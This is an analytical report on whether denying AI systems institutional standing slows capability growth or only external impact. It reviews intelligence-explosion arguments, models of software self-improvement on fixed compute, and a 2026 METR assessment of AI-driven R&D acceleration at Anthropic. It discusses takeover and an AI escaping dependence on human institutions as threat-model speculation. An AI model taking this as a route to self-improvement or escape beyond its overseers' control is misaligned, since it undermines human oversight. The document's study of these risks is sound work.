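# Do limits on institutional access slow the growth of AI capability, or only its effect on the world?

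## The argument from institutional standing and the two things it might limit

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in the abilities of AI systems that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good put the idea forward in 1965, and philosophers and computer scientists have disputed it ever since. One family of objections holds that people solve hard problems with the help of companies, universities, courts, banks and each other, so an AI system that has no standing with any organisation could achieve little, however clever it became. This is a serious objection to the story of a lone program that takes over the world economy, but it is much harder to see what force it has against a program that a company has put to work on its own AI, using its own computers.

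An agent has *institutional standing* when organisations, laws and people recognise it as entitled to act, for example to sign a contract, hold an account or enter a facility. *Granted access* is the computing power, code, data and tools that a laboratory has already given its AI systems. *Capability growth* is improvement in what AI systems can do when given a task, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory uses them. *External impact* is the change AI systems cause outside the laboratory through deployment, power they acquire, or *takeover*, in which AI systems or a small group using them gain control that others cannot reverse. A laboratory that kept its best models for its own work (*internal use*) could have a good deal of capability growth for a while with almost no external impact.

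### Good's argument and Chollet's reply

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use.

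In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later put the reasoning into premises. His version depends mostly on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%. Chalmers lists this second pattern, diminishing returns, as perhaps the most serious obstacle of its kind. It would stop an explosion even if every AI system had full institutional access.

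The central claim of *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, the software engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, is that intelligence depends on its situation. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and the culture. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop ordinary human intelligence, and a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a few days. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and expecting the whole line to produce more. A scientist who makes a breakthrough has relied heavily on computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation. Chollet suggests that the scientist's own thinking may matter little more than "the work of a single transistor on a chip", in a passage quoted in Crivello's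 *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*.

Chollet makes two claims that are easily confused. His claim about power is that intelligence alone does not bring control over one's circumstances, since people with exceptionally high IQs do not end up running the world. He also makes a claim about improvement, noting that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. He argues that civilisation as a whole will do that over a long time, and that the resulting AI systems will be no more able than we are to produce their own superiors unaided. He adds that science has advanced at a roughly linear pace, with physics progressing about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

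The two claims need different evidence. The careers of very clever people are some evidence of how much influence intelligence alone brings, but almost none of how quickly AI research would move if a thousand more such people worked on it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He agreed that intelligence alone has seldom given individuals their influence on history, and cited the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought that a simulated population of even average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. He also thought that science has been accelerating because scientists use its products to do more science.

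Chollet's view has respectable support from the study of distributed cognition, which treats a group of people and their tools as a single thinking system. In the classic case, *Cognition in the Wild*, the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) studied the navigation team on the bridge of a US Navy ship he called the *Palau*. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, recount that near harbour a team of up to ten people fixes the ship's position about every three minutes. Two operators, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks and report the bearings by intercom. A recorder logs the numbers and repeats them aloud, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart, where the small triangle between the lines gives the ship's position. Nobody on the bridge follows everything, and the person taking a bearing may think of it only as three digits. Seifert and Hutchins, in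 *Learning from Error*, found that the teams they watched made surprisingly many mistakes but caught virtually all of them, partly because a wrong bearing makes the triangle visibly larger. One could not have predicted the team's reliability by testing each sailor. Social position also matters, because rank affects who talks to whom and how.

### The standing argument, premise by premise

The argument from standing takes this picture and draws a legal and social consequence from it:

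1. Systems of people, tools, records and institutions solve hard problems. Single minds do not.
2. To work through such a system, an agent needs institutional standing.
3. AI systems have no institutional standing.
4. So AI systems, however intelligent, cannot act effectively.
5. Making a better AI is a hard problem, and solving it is a way of acting effectively.
6. So AI systems cannot improve AI, and there will be no intelligence explosion.

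Premise 3 is close enough to true at present. Premise 2 is plausible for many activities, such as renting a building, borrowing money or running a clinical trial. But the phrase "cannot act effectively" changes meaning during the argument. The first three premises support only a narrow reading, that an AI system cannot do things for which somebody must first recognise it. In the conclusion, the phrase means that an AI system cannot do anything difficult. Rewriting a training program and running it on a machine that is already switched on may be extremely difficult, but it requires no recognition from anybody outside the building.

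To conclude that a lack of institutional standing slows the growth of AI capability, the sceptic also has to claim that improving AI is itself an activity for which an AI system needs standing. This may be true of some of that work, but it is a factual claim about how AI research works, and the examples of octopus bodies and feral children are not evidence for it.

Chalmers distinguishes a *self-amplifying* capacity, one whose increase also increases the ability to build systems that have it, from the other capacities that people care about. Programming ability is his example of a self-amplifying capacity. His examples of the others include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world, and these grow explosively only to the extent that they increase with the self-amplifying capacity. An AI system without institutional standing might keep improving at programming and still be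 unable to order test tubes for an experiment.

He also sorts the possible obstacles to an explosion into three kinds. Structural obstacles include the diminishing returns above. Correlation obstacles arise if abilities don't rise together, since programming ability might soar while social or scientific skill stayed put. Manifestation obstacles arise when a system has a capacity but circumstances or motives keep it from being used. Lack of standing looks most like a manifestation obstacle. But Chalmers admits that the line between lacking a capacity and being kept from using it is blurry, because a shortage of resources could be described as either. An argument that slides from "cannot act" to "cannot improve" crosses that same line.

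### The separating reply

Someone who believes in the possibility of an explosion can answer the standing argument without denying that institutions matter. The answer separates research inside the laboratory from action outside it:

1. Improving AI inside a laboratory needs only compute, code, data and tools.
2. The laboratory has already given its AI systems these things.
3. An AI system can use what it has been given without any standing of its own.
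4. So lack of standing does not prevent AI systems from improving AI.
5. To change things outside the laboratory, an AI system does need others to recognise or admit it.
6. So lack of standing limits external impact alone.

This reply can draw on nearly everything in Hutchins. The sailor who reads off a bearing needs a place in the team, a working sight and an intercom, but he does not need any standing with the port of San Diego. The team can also vary in size, and Seifert and Hutchins note that one person usually navigates alone in open water. A laboratory that runs many copies of a model, with a shared store of code and a log of past experiments, has built its own distributed system. One can grant Chollet that every mind needs surroundings and still hold that the laboratory already contains most of the surroundings needed for this job.

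I would call the first four steps strong and the last one too strong, if a report like this allowed

 a verdict so early. The weak word is "already", in the second step. It describes one moment, and research goes on for years, during which the laboratory has to keep paying for chips and power. The first step may also leave something out, such as skills that a system can learn only by practising in the outside world. If either worry is sound, a limit that seems to fall on external impact could reach capability growth by a longer route.

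### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply goes through the essay passage by passage and mainly disputes the premise that civilisations solve hard problems and single minds do not. Yudkowsky states the general form of that premise as the claim that however far humanity gets on a problem with great effort, no single agent will get much further alone, and he gives counterexamples. One is Deep Blue in chess. Another is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely by playing against itself and passed the accumulated human knowledge of the game in three days. Even among humans, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of chess players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. If the general premise is false, Yudkowsky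 argues, Chollet has to explain why building AI should be an exception.

The counterexamples refute the general premise, but they are weaker evidence that AI research will progress as Go did. Go is a *well-specified task*, meaning one where anyone can clearly check success, and a program can play millions of games against itself with nothing from the outside world but electricity. A sceptic could reply that the counterexamples don't cover problems where checking an idea takes time, money or contact with reality. Only some AI research resembles Go in this respect, such as writing code that either passes its tests or fails them.

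Yudkowsky comes closest to the separating reply when he answers Chollet's remark that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". He imagines AI researchers who could think a thousand times faster inside a simulated environment, where they had computers but could run no new experiments in physics or biology. He would expect progress to speed up by perhaps a factor of 50, so that a decade of research would take about ten weeks.

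The factor of 50 is a guess, and it assumes a lot about waiting. If researchers spend a share *w* of their time waiting for computers, and only the rest of their work becomes a thousand times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1000).

With *w* at 2%, this comes to about 48, and with *w* at 20%, only about 5. Yudkowsky expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would keep the waiting down. Either way, the answer depends on *experiment compute*, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, not the power needed to run AI workers or train a final model. The formula does not include the researchers' legal status.

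Yudkowsky goes further than the separating reply on external impact. He suggests that an agent able to design proteins at will could build its own biological machinery and stop depending on most of the human economy. Lack of institutional standing would then not hold it back outside the laboratory either. He offers this as a challenge to Chollet and does not demonstrate it, so a reader can accept his claim about research without accepting this one.

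### Whose standing?

So far "standing" has meant the AI system's own, but a laboratory has far more. It signs leases, borrows money, hires people, buys chips and goes to court. The model can do none of this in its own name, but it hardly needs to for research because the laboratory does it instead. Human employees are in much the same position, since a junior researcher does not have to arrange the laboratory's electricity supply.

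A law that forbids AI systems to hold bank accounts would therefore not slow a model's research, but if banks closed the laboratory's accounts, the research would soon suffer because the laboratory could not pay its staff. External impact also depends on whose standing is limited. A model can change a great deal outside the laboratory without any standing of its own if its owner sells its work, signs its contracts and files its patents, so the fifth step of the separating reply holds best for an AI system that acts without such a sponsor.

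The table lists what capability growth consumes and who supplies it.

| Input | Who grants it | Once, or repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (chips already running) | The laboratory's managers, or a cloud company that rents chips to it | Repeatedly: managers allot it job by job, and rental contracts expire |
| Code | The laboratory | Once, for code that already exists |
| Research labour | The laboratory, which pays its staff and decides how many copies of a model to run | Repeatedly: wages for people, compute for copies |
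| Experiments | The laboratory; outside partners where a test needs the physical world | Repeatedly, for each experiment |
| Data | The laboratory for stored data; users, publishers and suppliers for fresh data | Once for stored data, repeatedly for fresh data |
| Money | Customers, investors, lenders or a parent company | Repeatedly |
| New chips | Chip makers, and governments that control exports | Repeatedly, with each order; delivered chips stay |
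| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators, or the laboratory's own plant | Continuously |
| Legal permission | Governments and courts, often simply by not forbidding the work | It lasts until someone withdraws it |

The separating reply is right that no row requires anyone to grant anything to the model in its own name. But the laboratory can keep only existing code and stored data indefinitely, and a court could order it to delete even those. Research labour is the row that AI changes most. Crivello observes that AI companies complain most about a shortage of talent, and that developers with one sufficiently capable AI could run a million copies of it, which nobody can do with a gifted human. Each copy still needs chips and electricity, so easing the talent shortage this way increases demand in those two rows.

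This suggests testing any proposed limit by asking which input, if any, it restricts and how soon that would slow growth. A ban on AI systems owning property restricts none of the inputs, as long as the laboratory can own things on the systems' behalf. A power cut removes electricity and stops training immediately.

If suppliers refuse to sell the laboratory new chips, its capability growth slows from the date the next chips were due, but does not stop. That growth depends on *effective compute*, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratory has been doubling both every year, so its effective compute quadruples annually. If deliveries stop, the chips it already has keep running, and effective compute still doubles each year for as long as software improves at the old pace.

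If AI systems improved the software fast enough, growth could even accelerate again on the fixed stock of chips. This would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Whether it can happen depends heavily on the *returns to software research*, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

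## Estimate how far software can improve on the compute already granted

The separating reply works only if better software keeps producing better software on chips that are already running. That depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how many ideas researchers have to test on a computer to find the good ones.

### When a loop on fixed chips speeds up

Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips never changes. When software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. But researchers find the easy ideas first. By the definition of *r*, a single doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore costs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, and twice as many researchers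 supply it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each doubling is quicker than the last, but the loop dies out if *r* is below 1, because each doubling is slower. The table below starts from a first doubling of six months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, gives this as roughly the recent pace of efficiency gains.

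| *r* | Each doubling's length, relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Time to a 32-fold gain | Sum of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months | 59 months | No finite sum |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 30 months | No finite sum |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months | 24 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months | 17 months | 20 months |

In the last two rows, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is impossible. With *r* at 1.2, software would be more than eight billion times as efficient after 33 doublings, and the 33rd would take less than five days. Long before the series finished, software would reach the minimum computation that a task requires. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that no program will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. So *r* has to fall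 to zero as software approaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden suggest that those limits lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can fully automate AI research. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 operations, and they assume that training this first AI takes about 10^28, so matching the efficiency of human learning would gain 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They then add 4 to 10 more for improvements on the brain itself, which learns from little data, much of it irrelevant, and cannot copy what it has learned from one part to another. They admit that this second estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork. The gains would also be much larger than the best historical example they cite, a hundredfold improvement over three years.

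Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters less in the short run than one would expect from the arguments about it. A laboratory that had fully automated its research but lost its supply of new chips would still make its software 32 times as efficient in about five years if *r* were 0.7, or in two years if *r* were 1.2. Forethought similarly thinks a fizzle might still bring a year or so of growth at about today's overall rate.

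### How good are the estimates of r?

Davidson and Houlden put *r* at about 1.2. They start from one measurement and adjust it five times.

| Step | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Measured gains in training efficiency for image recognition, relative to growth in the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also buys more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
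| Researchers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software advances towards its limits before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Davidson and Houlden call it the best data available. But it covers image recognition, whereas the AI systems that might automate research are language models. Epoch's figures for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for a group of general problem solvers. The chess figure is a slight problem for anyone who uses Deep Blue as a guide to how self-improvement would go.

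The five adjustments are all judgements, and together they first nearly triple the measured value and then cut it by 70%. The range of 0.4 to 3.6 is the central estimate divided and multiplied by three. Given that range, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn of "massive uncertainties" in every parameter.

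Davidson and Houlden lower *r* from 4 to 3 to account for fixed compute. This cut looks small because their equations give research labour and experiment compute equal weight. If both inputs grew equally fast in the years the data cover, freezing one of them should halve *r*, from 4 to 2. Applying the last two adjustments in proportion then gives about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Davidson and Houlden chose the smaller cut because they think the most important experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. On that view, more compute has not let laboratories run more of these experiments, because leading models have grown too. They may be right, but their median is above 1 only because of judgements like this one.

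They also allow for researchers getting in each other's way. The simple formula assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. In their version, doubling the number overnight speeds up progress by only about 23%, which multiplies the exponent in the formula by 0.3. The threshold stays at 1, but progress speeds up more gradually above it and slows down more gradually below it. With *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the doublings add up to about 176 months instead of 55.

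Davidson and Houlden still think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, because their loop starts fast. They imagine a laboratory replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Their measure of software progress counts gains in capability as well as efficiency. By that measure, software has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up would make it double about every 11 days.

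Running their method with the median values gives about 26 doublings in the first year, compared with four a year recently. That is six and a half years of software progress at the recent rate, or a little over three years of overall AI progress, since they attribute half of all AI progress to software. The pace peaks after about eight doublings, at only 16% above its starting level, and then declines as software approaches its limits. If the starting pace had held all year, software would have doubled 32 times. So at the median, the loop mostly delays diminishing returns for a few months, and the speed comes from the initial jump, which depends on what a laboratory can do with 900 times the labour and no extra compute for experiments.

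### Labour is not much use without experiments

An AI researcher who thinks of a better way to train a model usually has to train something to find out whether it works. Economists describe how well one input can stand in for another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, the standard constant-elasticity production function is

*R* = [½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

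Here *R* is research output, *L* is research labour and *C* is experiment compute, all measured relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed and labour unlimited, this leaves

*R* = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Unlimited labour can raise research output at most 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and at most 32-fold at five-sixths (about 0.83). At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no limit.

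| Elasticity σ | Output with 900 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | No ceiling |
| 1.5 | 151 | No ceiling |

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1 and flag this as an important assumption. If the true figure were 0.5, replacing the staff with a vast number of AI researchers would at most double research output, and the pace of progress could not increase eightfold.

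A ceiling on research output also breaks the loop, so software keeps improving but without an explosion. Once adding labour no longer helps, output stays the same while each doubling still requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 78% longer than the one before. If the first takes six months, the fifth would take about five years, compared with less than four months without the ceiling.

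*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from how AI companies respond to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity is high if companies readily swap one input for the other when prices change. The baseline model suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes, which would remove the ceiling, so a shortage of compute need not stop the loop. An alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the leading models, and its estimate is about zero. That would put the ceiling at 1, meaning that extra AI researchers achieve nothing unless the laboratory also gives them more compute.

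So the same study supports both sides, depending on which experiments count. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that they had limited data, especially on research compute and wages. Both later co-wrote a September 2026 paper that calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Newer work has not settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that make AI labour cheaper from gains that let AI do tasks only humans could do before. This distinction helps show when AI can replace human researchers, because a million cheap copies are little help if one essential task still needs a person. But its model leaves out experiment compute and therefore, the paper says, cannot show when a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion.

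### Can cheaper experiments get round the problem?

Believers in the loop have several replies, most of which Forethought sets out. The simplest is that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half as much computation as before, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. This seems right for experiments of a given size, and it may well apply to a good deal of research. But it does not help if the informative experiments are always the ones that use most of the laboratory's machines.

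Researchers could also run small experiments and extrapolate. Forethought cites GPT-4, some of whose properties OpenAI predicted from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI was predicting how a known method would scale. Choosing between new methods is harder, because the best one at small scale may not be the best at large scale. Some evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, whose work the September 2026 paper reviews. They estimated that progress in the main phase of training language models had amounted to a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. If that is right, a laboratory that used only small models would miss many of the gains.

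A third reply is that abundant labour would make each experiment more useful. Automated researchers could look for bugs before a run starts, choose runs more carefully and stop each one once the result was clear. They could also do more work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts, fine-tuning, or writing the programs around a model that let it use tools. Davidson and Houlden report interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. From this and some further assumptions, the interviewers calculated that full automation would speed up software progress 21-fold. But 900 times the labour on the same chips would leave each unit of labour with 900 times less compute, and none of the researchers interviewed had worked under similar conditions.

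Training time raises a similar worry, since a new model can take months to train no matter how many AI researchers a laboratory has. This worry has a better answer. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory can use a factor of 3 to shorten the training run and the remaining factor of 10 to improve the model. When Davidson and Houlden add this trade-off to their simulation, the results barely change. Training time would delay an explosion a little but would not prevent one.

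Experiment compute is therefore the biggest uncertainty about a laboratory cut off from new chips. The laboratory could reallocate some of the compute it had. One estimate is that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released. But any extra AI researchers would have to run on compute that the laboratory could otherwise use for experiments, unless better software frees up enough compute for them.

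### Is the loop strong enough today?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI systems would be enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This question, which applies directly to the cut-off laboratory, is about what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. They think Good was too confident, because full automation is not enough if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises too fast or if the loop runs short of some other input.

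The history of technology gives the sceptics plenty of support. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing amount of research. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same when they leave out any extra feedback. Forethought adds that, over several decades, close to half of all classes of algorithm saw almost no gains in efficiency on large problems. Progress in most fields would therefore peter out if the number of researchers stopped growing. AI might be different because AI systems can do AI research. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't settle the question, which also depends on how much research effort each improvement adds.

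Cunningham and colleagues measure this with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1.

The first term is essentially *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year and so, very approximately, have research staff and chips. For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Previous estimates imply that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle term, how much each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research, is the hardest to measure. It has to be at least 15% for the product to exceed 1. Based on engineers'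 reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

In the simple model at the start of this section, doubling software efficiency doubled research effort. On these figures, doubling it currently multiplies research effort by only about 1.5. Each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last, which is close to the row for *r* = 0.7 in the first table. So a laboratory that lost all outside inputs today would probably keep improving its software, but more and more slowly.

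The 9% figure is not very reliable, because it comes from people's own reports of their productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the return has been rising. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on their assumption that software efficiency triples each year. One of the estimates they list, which covers the whole process of building a model, is that efficiency grows tenfold. Putting that figure into their formula roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, in which case the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself. But laboratories have recently devoted far more compute to AI researchers. If research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining seems more likely than not, but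 a little new data could overturn it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some relevant measurements, which need a separate look.

Another 2026 paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also finds a borderline result. According to Import AI, a newsletter whose author works with one of the paper's economists at Anthropic, fully automating software research alone would only just reach the threshold for explosive growth. The same economists estimate that returns to research are about five times as high in hardware as in software. If so, a laboratory without access to better chips would lack the hardware feedback loop, which is the stronger of the two.

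Even a loop that passed the test might soon fail it. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. AI can then cut the total compute by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making existing programs run faster, and least where it takes many, such as choosing a new design for the model itself. They therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve slow it down.

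Cunningham and colleagues also consider a form of acceleration that bears directly on the separating reply. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. These might improve quickly while the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improved slowly, perhaps for lack of data. A laboratory could then have a narrow intelligence explosion with little visible effect outside it. They admit that the division is too clean, since skill at optimising programs would probably carry over to mathematics and much of coding. But it is one way that capability could grow faster than its external impact for reasons unrelated to institutional standing.

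### A compute limit is not a standing limit

One could read the evidence on experiments as support for Chollet. An AI system cannot improve itself without machines on which to test its ideas, and those machines belong to companies, which are institutions. On this reading, the system's lack of institutional standing holds it back.

This confuses a limit on compute with a limit on standing, which is probably the most common mistake in this part of the debate. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed number of chips, unlimited research labour can at most double research output, even if a government grants the laboratory's AI systems full legal personality. The same ceiling would apply to brilliant human researchers with citizenship and university posts.

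New legal rights could raise the ceiling only if AI systems used them to obtain more compute than the laboratory would have bought anyway. That is possible, but when a laboratory can't get the chips it wants, the cause is usually a shortage of money, factory capacity, electricity or export licences. Sceptics who think a shortage of compute for experiments will prevent an intelligence explosion may well be right, but their case doesn't depend on the argument from standing.

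Institutions could still slow capability growth even if *r* is estimated to be above 1. Every calculation here assumes that the existing chips stay switched on and that the laboratory keeps letting its AI systems use them. An owner who shuts down half the machines halves the compute for experiments, whatever the value of *r*.

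## Check the estimate against measurements inside the laboratories

The estimate that the loop cannot yet sustain itself depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The models' rate of improvement is a better check. If AI has made research much faster, that rate should have risen once a laboratory's staff came to rely on AI, and nothing else should explain the rise. For a long time nobody outside the companies could run this check, because laboratories keep their newest models and best records private.

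In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened many of its records to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, internal surveys and counts of code, and they interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so the assessment rests on records and interviews.

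### Twice as fast, by one index

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, makes a poor ruler because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. Epoch's index gets round this by giving every benchmark a difficulty *D* and every model an ability *C*, and fitting both to all the available results at once. The expected score is

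1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark scores 73%, one 30 points above scores 95%, and one 40 points above scores 98%. Those last ten points hardly show on this test, but they would show clearly on a harder one, and the index joins all the tests into one scale.

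On this scale, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They had not expected this beforehand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

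The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers error in each model's score, but not uncertainty about which models to compare or how the difficulty of tasks is spread along the scale. Suppose, for illustration, that models gained 14 points in one year and 27 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. The later points come from very hard tasks that no early model could do, so the early results are little help in judging how far apart those tasks lie. If they lie closer together than the index places them, the 27 points might shrink to 15 and the ratio to 1.1. METR's staff tried other assumptions about difficulty and got ratios from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, they said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

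Some of the evidence comes from models that no customer had used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to including the unreleased models. The newer internal models make it harder to believe that progress took a single step up with Claude Mythos and then continued at the old pace, though Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue this.

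### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Faster progress supports the idea of a loop only if AI caused it. METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They think other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them.

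The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and AI contributes about 0.72. Without AI, progress would have run at about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI multiplied the overall pace by about 1.6. The effect on software alone would be larger. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the contribution of compute has kept growing at its usual rate, then software progress runs at 2.8 times its old rate. Without AI it would have reached only 1.36 times, so AI roughly doubled the pace of software progress.

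That gives a rough check on the dispute over experiment compute. A doubling of software progress is hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, an elasticity of substitution of about zero. But it is compatible with an elasticity only slightly above 0.5, in which case AI can't speed up software progress much more than twofold on a given stock of chips and may already have brought most of that gain. It is equally compatible with an elasticity of 1, in which case AI must have made researchers about four times as productive.

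Choosing between these requires knowing how much more productive the researchers are, and the evidence on that is poor. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a firmer number, eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argues from the increase in code that, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption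 about quality is a large one.

### The bottlenecks nobody outside can check

METR's staff also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months. They saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. They were not confident in this, because their understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave them more detail.

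This finding matters most for the argument about access, but the public is least able to check it. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of the various bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material. Its staff admit that, because of the redactions, readers have to trust their judgement far more than would be ideal.

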